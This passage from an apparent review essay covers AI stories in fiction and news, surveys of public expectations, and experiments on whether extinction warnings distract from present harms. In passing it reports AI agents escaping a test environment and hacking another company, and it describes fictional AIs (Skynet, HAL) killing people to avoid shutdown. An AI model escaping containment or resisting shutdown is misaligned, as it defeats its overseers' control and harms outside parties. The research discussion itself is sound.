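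Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, and a group led by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit have each described how gradual change could also lead to catastrophe. In Kulveit's version, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer need or serve them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out society's resistance. They include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it, so in them people lose their jobs and influence without mounting any serious opposition. He thinks this omission makes the scenarios unlikely to unfold as written. The opposition might still fail, however, and Jedlička himself expects the conflict to be disruptive.

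He also thinks that some of the worst upheaval could come from people's expectations, before the technology itself arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Beliefs about AI, well founded or not, could also change what happens.

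## What fiction and news lead people to expect of AI

Far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read Bostrom, and many follow AI only through the news. Jedlička suggests that expectations can cause upheaval before the technology does. If so, it matters where people get their expectations. Researchers have described the stories in some detail but have much less evidence that the stories change what people expect.

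### Four hopes, each with a fear inside it

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal worked together at the University of Cambridge on a project about AI stories. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 works from the English-speaking West, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. Many stories contain both halves of a pair:

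| Hope | Matching fear | A story with both |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI gives us much longer lives | Inhumanity: we lose our identity | "Be Right Back" (*Black Mirror*, 2013): a bereaved woman buys a replica of her partner and finds that it isn't him |
| Ease: AI frees us from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs us | *WALL-E* (2008): machines look after people so thoroughly that they can barely walk |
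| Gratification: AI fulfils our desires | Alienation: we stop needing one another | *Her* (2013): a lonely man falls in love with his operating system, which eventually leaves him |
| Dominance: AI gives us power over others | Uprising: AI turns on us | *The Terminator* (1984): Skynet, a computer network built for defence, attacks humanity |

The pairs are categories, not counts, so they don't show which story is most common. The survey also mixed novels with serious forecasts, so the pairs can't show whether novelists or engineers thought of a particular hope first.

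Cave and Dihal think the hopes are unstable, because whatever would fulfil them also makes the fears possible. In *The automaton chronicles* (2018), they wrote that people want to create beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". In the summary of a lecture, Dihal describes the problem as one of autonomy, because the humanlike qualities a machine would need to do what we hope would also let it choose not to.

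This explains the fear of an uprising well, but machines can make people obsolete without disobeying them. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to serve people and guard them from harm take over every activity that might hurt someone, until people have nothing left to do. Many extinction warnings also fit this explanation awkwardly. They belong with "uprising" because the machine ends up in charge, but the AI in *AI 2027*, for example, kills people because they are in its way, which isn't quite a rebellion.

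Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, tested the related idea that a robot's autonomy feeds both hope and fear, and so gives people more mixed opinions of it. Of 163 German students, half read about a home robot that waits for commands, and half about the same robot acting on its own initiative. The second group reported feeling more torn, but the two groups did not differ in how far they held positive and negative opinions at the same time. The difference in feeling was no longer statistically significant once Stapels and Eyssel controlled for how comfortable each student was with technology. The test was mild, however, because the boldest thing the robot did in the scene was suggest some music.

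### Why the stories run to extremes

In 2017 and 2018, the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of science) and a Cambridge research centre held four workshops on AI stories for more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and policymakers. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) reports their conclusion that popular stories about AI focused too much on machines with humanlike bodies, tended towards utopia or catastrophe, and came from too narrow a range of authors.

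The explanations for why film and news so often show AI as a frightening robot are mostly practical. Film and television need visible bodies, and an actor's is the easiest to film. Stories need conflict, and a world in which nothing goes wrong is dull. Studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. Journalists short of time use stock pictures, and many British newspapers and websites illustrated articles on AI safety with the Terminator. These pressures would favour frightening robots whether or not AI was dangerous, so the number of frightening films is not evidence either way.

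Participants in the Royal Society workshops also considered how exaggerated stories had affected earlier technologies. In 1954, the head of the American atomic agency promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and people were still citing this as an inflated claim decades later. The participants feared that utopian stories about AI could likewise create a bubble and damage public trust when it burst, and that dystopian stories could lead to bad regulation or distract people from existing problems such as biased decisions and loss of privacy.

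Some of their judgements about the technology now look wrong. They thought many stories dealt with things "decades if not centuries away", but eight years later OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company.

In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) asked which stories about AI were absent. They interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and education in the summer of 2020. One described a "story crisis", in which technology companies and others tell stories to further their own agendas. The scholars described four dominant kinds of story. The hopeful ones are too optimistic or treat AI as magic, while the fearful ones show it overtaking humanity or threatening somebody's job or safety.

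The scholars wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI, such as cooking, gardening and caring for the elderly, and about climate change and social justice. They also wanted to hear from people other than technology companies, the media and science-fiction writers. Chubb and colleagues suggest that everyday stories are rare because they attract less attention and so earn less advertising money.

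The interviews show what specialists thought was missing, not what was actually missing. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their questions encouraged the specialists to take the dominant stories for granted. Some of the themes listed as missing, such as health, were already in newspapers, where journalists had been writing hopefully about AI in medicine for years.

### What the news has reported

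News reports expressed alarm about thinking machines before anyone had coined the term "artificial intelligence". A blog post by Oxford University Press (2018) collects examples from the British press of the 1940s and early 1950s. One article warned that humans might become extinct as "victims of their own brain products". When a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer went on display, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

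The computer scientists Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz tracked keywords and tone in *New York Times* coverage of AI from 1986 to 2016. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, summarise the result as growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. Throughout the period, the coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic. Fast and Horvitz studied only one newspaper, and because their data end six years before ChatGPT, their results are now a historical baseline.

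The largest recent count covers 27 countries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They had a language model, GPT-4o, pick out the articles that described any effect of AI, good or bad, and then list the bad ones. It found 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm or risk. They then sorted the harms into categories, and one article could fall into several:

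| Kind of harm or risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

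Existential risk appeared in about one in 14 of the articles that mentioned any harm, and in just under 3 per cent of all the articles about AI. These figures overstate the coverage of extinction, because the category also includes wars and cyber conflicts that could follow from losing control of AI. About 16,000 other articles described an effect of AI but no harm, which suggests that purely favourable articles were about as common as those that mentioned a harm.

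These figures are approximate. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders about which category a harm belonged to, and an error of a few percentage points would be large for a category of 7 per cent. Allaham and colleagues also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and dead links. They didn't weight articles by prominence, so a front-page interview about extinction counted the same as a paragraph in the business section. Still, the gap between 7 per cent and 51 per cent is too wide for such errors to explain, so extinction was a minor theme in the news in the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

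*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent against 6.8) and environmental damage much less often (0.7 against 2.4). Europe and the Middle East had the highest share of coverage about existential risk, at 9 per cent, and Africa had the lowest. Coverage differed between countries for every kind of risk except privacy and security.

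*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. The study used two language models to state the moral of each article in a sentence and reduce it to keywords. The morals of North American articles more often concerned risk, greed, exploitation and bias, while those of articles from elsewhere more often concerned development, progress and cooperation. Such differences may reflect journalism more than AI itself.

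Piper and Pearman also sampled 4,000 articles mainly about other subjects from the same sources. They estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33 per cent chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions and 41 per cent for North American articles about other subjects.

In a second test, Piper and Pearman found that North American articles about AI carried a cautionary moral more often, by 15 percentage points. The gap fell to 5 points after they adjusted for how negative each article was. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because a warning about AI usually makes an article more negative, so the adjustment removes part of what they were trying to measure. The comparison with other news doesn't have this problem and supports their conclusion that much of the caution is a regional habit.

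Governments can also influence the tone of coverage. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study which found that Chinese state-aligned media constantly expressed national pride and optimism and rarely mentioned risks. Readers would be misled if they judged the danger by either country's coverage.

Both large studies use articles from 2024 or earlier, about two years before Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of extinction on television, so they can't show how much of the news is about extinction now.

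### What the British public had heard

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented all eight stories from Cave and Dihal's four pairs to an online panel of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. Each story was a single sentence, such as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us" for uprising. Respondents said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it on a scale from concerned to excited, and whether they thought it would come true.

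| Story | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Even a "perfect friend, there to listen whenever we need" worried almost three times as many people as it excited. Cave and colleagues think this supports the idea that people sense the fears that accompany these hopes. A simpler explanation, that many people distrust AI however it is described, would fit the figures equally well.

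The best-known stories about AI are not always the ones people think most likely. More people had heard of an AI uprising than of AI strengthening the military, yet more people expected the military story to come true. More people even thought the military story likely than said they had heard it. People evidently judge some of these ideas for themselves, perhaps from what they know of governments and armies, rather than simply absorbing their expectations from stories.

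The survey also can't show how many people expected extinction, because the sentence about uprising doesn't refer to anyone dying. A person could agree that computers will become more powerful than us and look forward to it, as Moravec did.

Cave and colleagues found that 39 per cent of people with less education and lower incomes had heard the uprising story, compared with 47 per cent of better-off and better-educated people. They had expected the opposite, because British tabloids often illustrate articles about AI with the Terminator. More men (48 per cent) than women (39 per cent) knew the story. Cave and colleagues suggest that this is because writers and film-makers have long aimed science fiction at teenage boys, though they did not ask people what they watched.

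They also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42 per cent gave a plausible definition and 25 per cent mentioned robots. Nearly 8 per cent expressed anxiety instead of defining it, some with a single word such as "creepy". Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot child who wants his mother to love him, and two named *The Terminator*. These numbers are tiny, but they show that some people remember fictional robots that aren't killers.

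### Whether films change what people expect

Researchers often say that films shape attitudes to robots, but few have tested this. Stapels and Eyssel, for instance, open their paper by saying that films contribute to mixed feelings about robots, but their experiment involves no films.

In *Great Expectations?*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019), two psychologists in Germany, first interviewed 13 students about social robots, meaning robots that interact with people. Nine students referred to robot films, and seven mentioned the fear that robots might rise against humans. The psychologists then surveyed 433 people online, showing them a list of 16 films and series, from *Forbidden Planet* to *Westworld*, and asking which robot characters they remembered, what real robots could do and whether robots might become a threat.

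People with more experience of robots thought robots were more capable (standardised coefficient 0.36). On the model's estimate, a person one standard deviation above average in experience would rate robots' capability about a third of a standard deviation above average. Those who thought robots more capable also expected them to play a larger part in daily life (coefficient 0.60). Multiplying the two coefficients gives a modest indirect link of about 0.2 between experience and expecting robots in daily life.

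Horstmann and Krämer's measure of "experience" combined knowing fictional robots, having seen news reports or documentaries about real ones, and having met a real one. Fictional robots contributed the most to this measure, but the figure of 0.36 doesn't isolate the effect of films. In a separate analysis, people who knew more of the hostile film robots were also more likely to expect real robots to become a threat.

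Horstmann and Krämer surveyed people at only one moment, so their results can't establish their claim that films "lead to" high expectations. People who already believe robots are capable and important may watch more films about them. Horstmann and Krämer did account for people's enthusiasm for technology, which rules out one alternative explanation but not the possibility that the expectations came first. They recruited participants largely through Facebook groups and other websites, and 71 per cent were women, so the results may not apply to the general public.

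Their figures also count against the idea that screen robots are mostly monsters. On average, people remembered 4.3 robots that audiences tend to like, such as R2-D2 and WALL-E, and 3.3 hostile ones. They rated relations between humans and robots on screen almost exactly midway between bad and good. Their average expectation of a robot threat was 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint.

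"Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No" (2018), a survey experiment by the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more strongly opposed to autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which select and attack targets without a person deciding to fire. This too is a correlation. The films may have put people off such weapons, or people who choose these films may differ from others in ways that also affect their politics. Experimenters can randomly choose whom to remind of a film just before asking for their opinion, but they can't randomly assign which films people watch over their lives.

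To test whether fiction changes what people expect of AI, researchers could randomly choose who watches a particular film and question everyone again weeks later. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a roughly similar experiment that used written descriptions of AI, but reading a paragraph in a survey is a poor substitute for watching a feature film. Until someone runs the experiment with a film, the evidence shows only that people who know a lot of robot fiction expect somewhat more of robots, both good and bad, not that the fiction caused those expectations.

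### The trouble with the Terminator

Researchers' two main complaints about *The Terminator* as a picture of AI risk are that its machine has a human body and that it hates us. Cave and colleagues worry that people who imagine AI as a robot will think about "gun-toting killer robots" and overlook problems such as biased algorithms. The film also makes extinction warnings easy to mock. Someone who thinks the warnings are about metal soldiers can reply that nobody is building an army of them, and someone who thinks they are about hatred can reply that software has no feelings.

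The complaint about bodies is fair, because the systems that worry Yudkowsky or Kokotajlo run in datacentres and would at first act through computer networks and the people who use them. The complaint about hatred fits the famous metal skull of the *Terminator* films better than it fits their plot. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) describes Skynet as becoming self-aware and seeing humans as a threat. In the 1991 sequel, it attacks after its frightened operators try to switch it off. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, starts killing the crew after learning that they may disconnect him, and he has no body apart from the ship. Both resist being shut down, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

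The films may mislead people more by being too reassuring. A story needs a conflict that either side could win, so Skynet leaves survivors, who fight back for decades. In MIRI's account, people would have no chance against a superintelligence. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, can also reassure. Dihal points out in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that the laws are "a storytelling device", yet a 100-page US Navy report referred to them. Many of Asimov's plots come from the ways the laws go wrong.

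Defenders of fiction reply that it lets people think about a danger they have never seen. Good made this point in 1965, when he followed his condition that the machine be docile with the remark, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The philosopher Luciano Floridi quotes Good's argument in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016) but disagrees. He compares the future of AI to a dark room in which people panic about monsters when they could turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture. Floridi dismissed such fears because he thought true AI "utterly implausible", but AI systems have since done many things that he would have had trouble imagining.

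Some of the Royal Society's participants thought that fear had been useful before, because stories about nuclear disaster had helped to make engineers and regulators take safety seriously from an early stage. However, Hiroshima had already shown what a nuclear weapon could do, so it is hard to know how much the stories added. No comparable disaster has happened with AI, so people have had to rely more on fiction to imagine one. Fiction can give them the picture that Anders thought they lacked, of a harm too large to imagine unaided. But it isn't evidence of how likely the harm is, and a vivid film may make an unlikely event feel probable.

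Both sides could be right, and an experiment could test their claims. Researchers could show one group *The Terminator*, another a film in which an AI without a body harms people through indifference, and a third something unrelated. Some weeks later, they would ask all the participants how worried they were about AI and what might go wrong. If the defenders are right, both AI films should help people describe ways of losing control of a machine. If the critics are right, the people who saw *The Terminator* should mostly describe armed robots.

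## Whether extinction warnings change minds or crowd out present harms

Researchers have tried something similar to that experiment with headlines, articles, a public lecture and politicians' speeches, but nobody has yet run it with films. Some of this work tests the distraction hypothesis, the claim that extinction warnings draw concern or resources away from AI's present harms.

The hypothesis that extinction warnings crowd out present harms combines two claims. The first is that people who read that AI might kill everybody will then worry less about biased hiring software or faked videos. The second is that institutions such as legislatures, newspapers and foundations, which have limited time and money, might spend them on the wrong danger. Either claim could be true without the other. A voter can worry about several things at once, but a committee that uses its only hearing to discuss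 extinction can't hold another on biased software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, distinguishes the two claims and treats the one about institutions as unsettled. Experiments on readers can test only the claim about individuals.

### Five headlines about extinction

The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Everyone in the first and third was American, and half of the 3,000 people in the second were British.

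Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about present harms, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits.

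In Study 1, people rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up how likely a harm was with how serious it would be. In Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, and in Study 3 they asked all three questions. These were the effects of the extinction headlines:

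| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
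| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would be expected to pass by chance alone, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

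The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. An effect of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up by one point. Present harms still worried people more. In Study 3, every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and that present harms were more likely. Most of the estimated effects on concern about present harms are positive, so if anything the extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about those too.

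The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a fall, since a biased algorithm may look like a smaller problem next to human extinction. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the threshold but is hardly different from 0.049, so the result deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests.

Study 3 included the same question and found a rise of 0.11. That figure and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42. But unlike the earlier study, Study 3 had no British participants, and people rated every statement instead of one picked at random from each category, which may have changed how they used the scale. A plain average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten, which is very small even if it reflects distraction.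 In the text, Hoes and Gilardi are more cautious than in their title, reporting no "consistent evidence" that the warnings distract.

The experiments can't show whether the effects lasted, because people answered right after reading the headlines once. The participants came from Prolific, a website whose members take surveys for pay, and might not react as other people do. The results in the table are also statements of opinion, which participants could make without giving anything up.

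Ratings may be a poor way to detect distraction, because people can rate every danger nine out of ten even though their attention and money are limited. People in Study 3 rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, which is strange if they were comparing extinction with misinformation. They may just have given a high score to anything that sounded bad. Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank the outcomes in the first two studies, but their main conclusion depends on the ratings.

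### Three articles and a lecture

A headline conveys little of an argument, but participants in *Does anthropomorphic language impact public perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) read excerpts from three articles and had to pass a comprehension test. The study mainly tested whether human-like language misleads readers, as many critics believe. One version of a text said that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while another referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Among the 718 people who read these neutral articles, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes.

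Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks and other grave harms, which compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second, meaning that the data fit a change that many times better than no change.

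Readers came away thinking worse of AI, but the result was inconclusive on whether they accepted the idea at the centre of most extinction warnings, that people might lose control of it. They also described a chatbot in slightly more human-like terms. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this last effect strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7.

The same group provides modest evidence against the charge that such warnings let companies escape blame. After reading the packet, people held developers about as responsible as before for harms such as a chatbot's mistakes. The data fitted no change about three times better than they fitted a change.

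Hou and colleagues included the Doomsday group to check that a text could change opinions at all, and the design is better suited to that than to measuring the effect of a warning. They compared readers only with their own earlier answers, so some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers expected. The questions about testing and loss of control also differed before and after reading, so part of any change in those answers may come from the different questions. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, which makes that result more trustworthy.

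*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who heard a warning about extinction from AI in person. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes in March 2026. Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. Of the about 180 people who came, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

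The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers moved most:

| How familiar people were with the argument | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
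|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderately | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This audience was far from typical. Its median answer before the talk was in the range of 40 to 60 per cent, whereas the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave 5 per cent on a similar question. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher figure afterwards, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was also assessing the effect of his own lecture. The pattern among newcomers is still believable, because people who already knew the argument had less to learn from it. The reversal among experts depends on two people and could easily be chance.

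Kestin and Soares's survey suggests that extinction warnings may have less effect as more people become familiar with them. They didn't ask about present harms, so the survey doesn't test whether the warnings distract people from those harms.

### Which warnings people say would make them act

Campaigners need people to act as well as worry. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

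Of the six topics, jobs came first, and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was last or second to last in most demographic groups, though adults under 25 ranked it fourth.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public with AI risk. They think the danger of extinction is real and want regulation to reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction warnings to fail. But Seismic had already recommended jobs and children as themes, based on its earlier polling, and the new test supported that advice.

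Forced choices can make a good message look bad, because one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings avoid this problem but can hide a trade-off. The forced-choice test also had no control group, so it can't show how many people any message would persuade. The results also depend on how well Trippenbach and colleagues wrote the messages. A single message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made its user doubt reality, pulled down the average for mental health.

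A randomised British trial suggests the same thing. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the research group Social Change Lab measured willingness to act among 3,467 adults in March 2026, after they had read about various harms from AI. Environmental damage scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are presumably relative to the most mobilising harm, so 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

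Jobs came first by a wide margin in the American test but only in the middle of the British index. Trippenbach and colleagues saw a hint of this in their focus groups, where people cared a great deal about their jobs but thought retraining was their own responsibility, so a danger can worry people without seeming political.

### What utopian promises do

Fewer experiments have tested utopian promises, and the best one concerns work. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement that automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs. Others read a pessimistic statement about lost jobs and worse conditions, or a balanced one, while a control group read nothing.

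In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, while the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 and the balanced one by 4. The optimistic statement also lowered willingness to sign a petition about AI by 3 points. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign, though it had the largest effect on support for intervention.

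Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had fallen, which may have masked the effect of reading a few paragraphs. The smaller sample could also have missed a weak effect. But this is one of the few attempts to check whether a story about AI has a lasting influence on opinion, and the result is a reason to be cautious about answers given minutes after reading a text.

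The statements about jobs were mild compared with promises to end disease or death. In July and August 2026, the research company Engagious tested claims closer to those promises in focus groups, where conservatives and liberals used dials to show their reactions as they listened. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants disbelieved many of the claims that AI would rapidly improve health, lifespans, food production and the economy. They also didn't think AI would solve its own energy problem.

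Engagious had more success with warnings of catastrophe, but only on the second attempt. In the first round, its script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, it replaced them with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about this, and many were horrified. They began to bring up *The Terminator* and *2001*, though the new script had mentioned Hollywood and science fiction.

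The groups were small, and Engagious changed several parts of the script at once, so the Hugging Face story may not account for all of the improvement. The script began with jobs, children and privacy, then moved to the break-in and finally to catastrophe. Engagious used present harms to make the future danger believable, which would make little sense if people could worry about only one of them.

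### Why a warning might persuade but not mobilise

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with things they can connect to their own lives.

The first reason doesn't explain the results well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death on a huge scale, yet they did better than messages about existential risk in the same test. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a similar problem, the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. They attribute the film's success to many viewers' memories of bombed cities in the Second World War, which is an appeal to their third reason. The second reason may explain why some readers find *AI 2027* unbelievable, but people don't have to imagine exponential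 growth to understand a short message that AI could kill everyone.

The third reason is more promising, and two recent studies on other topics tested something like it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives during a future misfortune, while an AI system suggested how to continue. In one study, the misfortune was a 14-month wait for a specialist doctor, caused by a cut in training grants. In the other, it was a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Other participants read a ready-made story or wrote about something unrelated.

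Participants felt both dangers were closer when they wrote about themselves than when they were given a ready-made story. The difference was similar for science funding (0.36 standard deviations) and satellites (0.38). The effects on policy views differed much more, at 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Some of that gap may be because Ashkinaze and colleagues asked different policy questions in the two studies. Even so, making AI catastrophe feel personal might not be enough to win support for a law to prevent it.

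Changing someone's mind may also be a separate task from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI chatbots urged British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from animal welfare to nuclear disarmament. In the second experiment, a conversation of a few minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But an approach's effect on opinions was only weakly correlated with its effect on signing, at 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few versions to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, it is suggestive that supplying facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures.

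Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinion changes came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. This may explain the findings on extinction better than any fear of death. A warning can persuade a sceptic that the danger is possible rather than absurd, which would show up in Hoes and Gilardi's ratings. But a petition depends on people who already care, and far more people already care about children or jobs than about extinction.

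People can also think extinction is important without feeling any urgency about it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies in the United States and China in which people said that preventing human extinction from any cause was a priority and deserved far more resources. But the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent. Someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely in their lifetime, and has no idea how to prevent it, may reasonably choose to act on a more immediate concern, such as by signing a petition about a local data centre.

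If so, campaigners' requests may matter as much as their warnings. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that people supported six specific policies, such as federal testing of AI systems and a compulsory off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments directly asked people to sign something. The effects were fairly consistent across subjects, including nuclear disarmament, so talk of mass death evidently doesn't stop people from signing when they are asked to sign something specific.

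### An experiment that could settle it

Petitions are a better test than opinions, but only if people actually sign them. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign one, but only about 3 per cent did so on the petition website. Part of the gap arose because people had to wait until the end of the survey and then follow a link. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's Manifund page seeking money for its research, calls the distance between concern and action a "mobilization gap". It lists the possibility that messages might work in an experiment but fail outside it among the project's main risks.

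A better experiment would randomly assign people to read an extinction warning, a report on present harms, a utopian promise or something unrelated to AI. Half of each group would also learn about a specific bill they could support. Everyone would then get £10 to split between themselves and three charities, one working on AI catastrophe, one on AI's present harms and one on something unrelated to AI. Unlike rating each concern separately, splitting a fixed sum forces people to choose. If the extinction warning distracts people from present harms, those who read it should give less to the present-harms charity than those who read the unrelated text. If they give more to the catastrophe charity but take the extra money from their own share or the unrelated charity, the warning has raised concern about catastrophe without crowding out present harms.

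Participants would need to read such texts more than once, because people encounter these stories repeatedly in ordinary life. Repetition may not add much. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI system covertly argued one side of the debate on universal basic income for two months, and opinions barely moved. But views on basic income may be firmer than views on AI, and a news story isn't covert persuasion. So researchers would have to test repeated extinction warnings directly and question people again some months after the last one.

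The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose 3 per cent of the control group sign a petition and a warning raises that to 4 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about this many people:

16 × 0.035 × 0.965 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 5,400

Here 0.035 is the average signing rate, 0.965 is the share who don't sign, and 0.01 is the difference to detect. Four groups would need 21,600 people in total, twice as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Splitting each group to test the effect of mentioning a bill would require even more.

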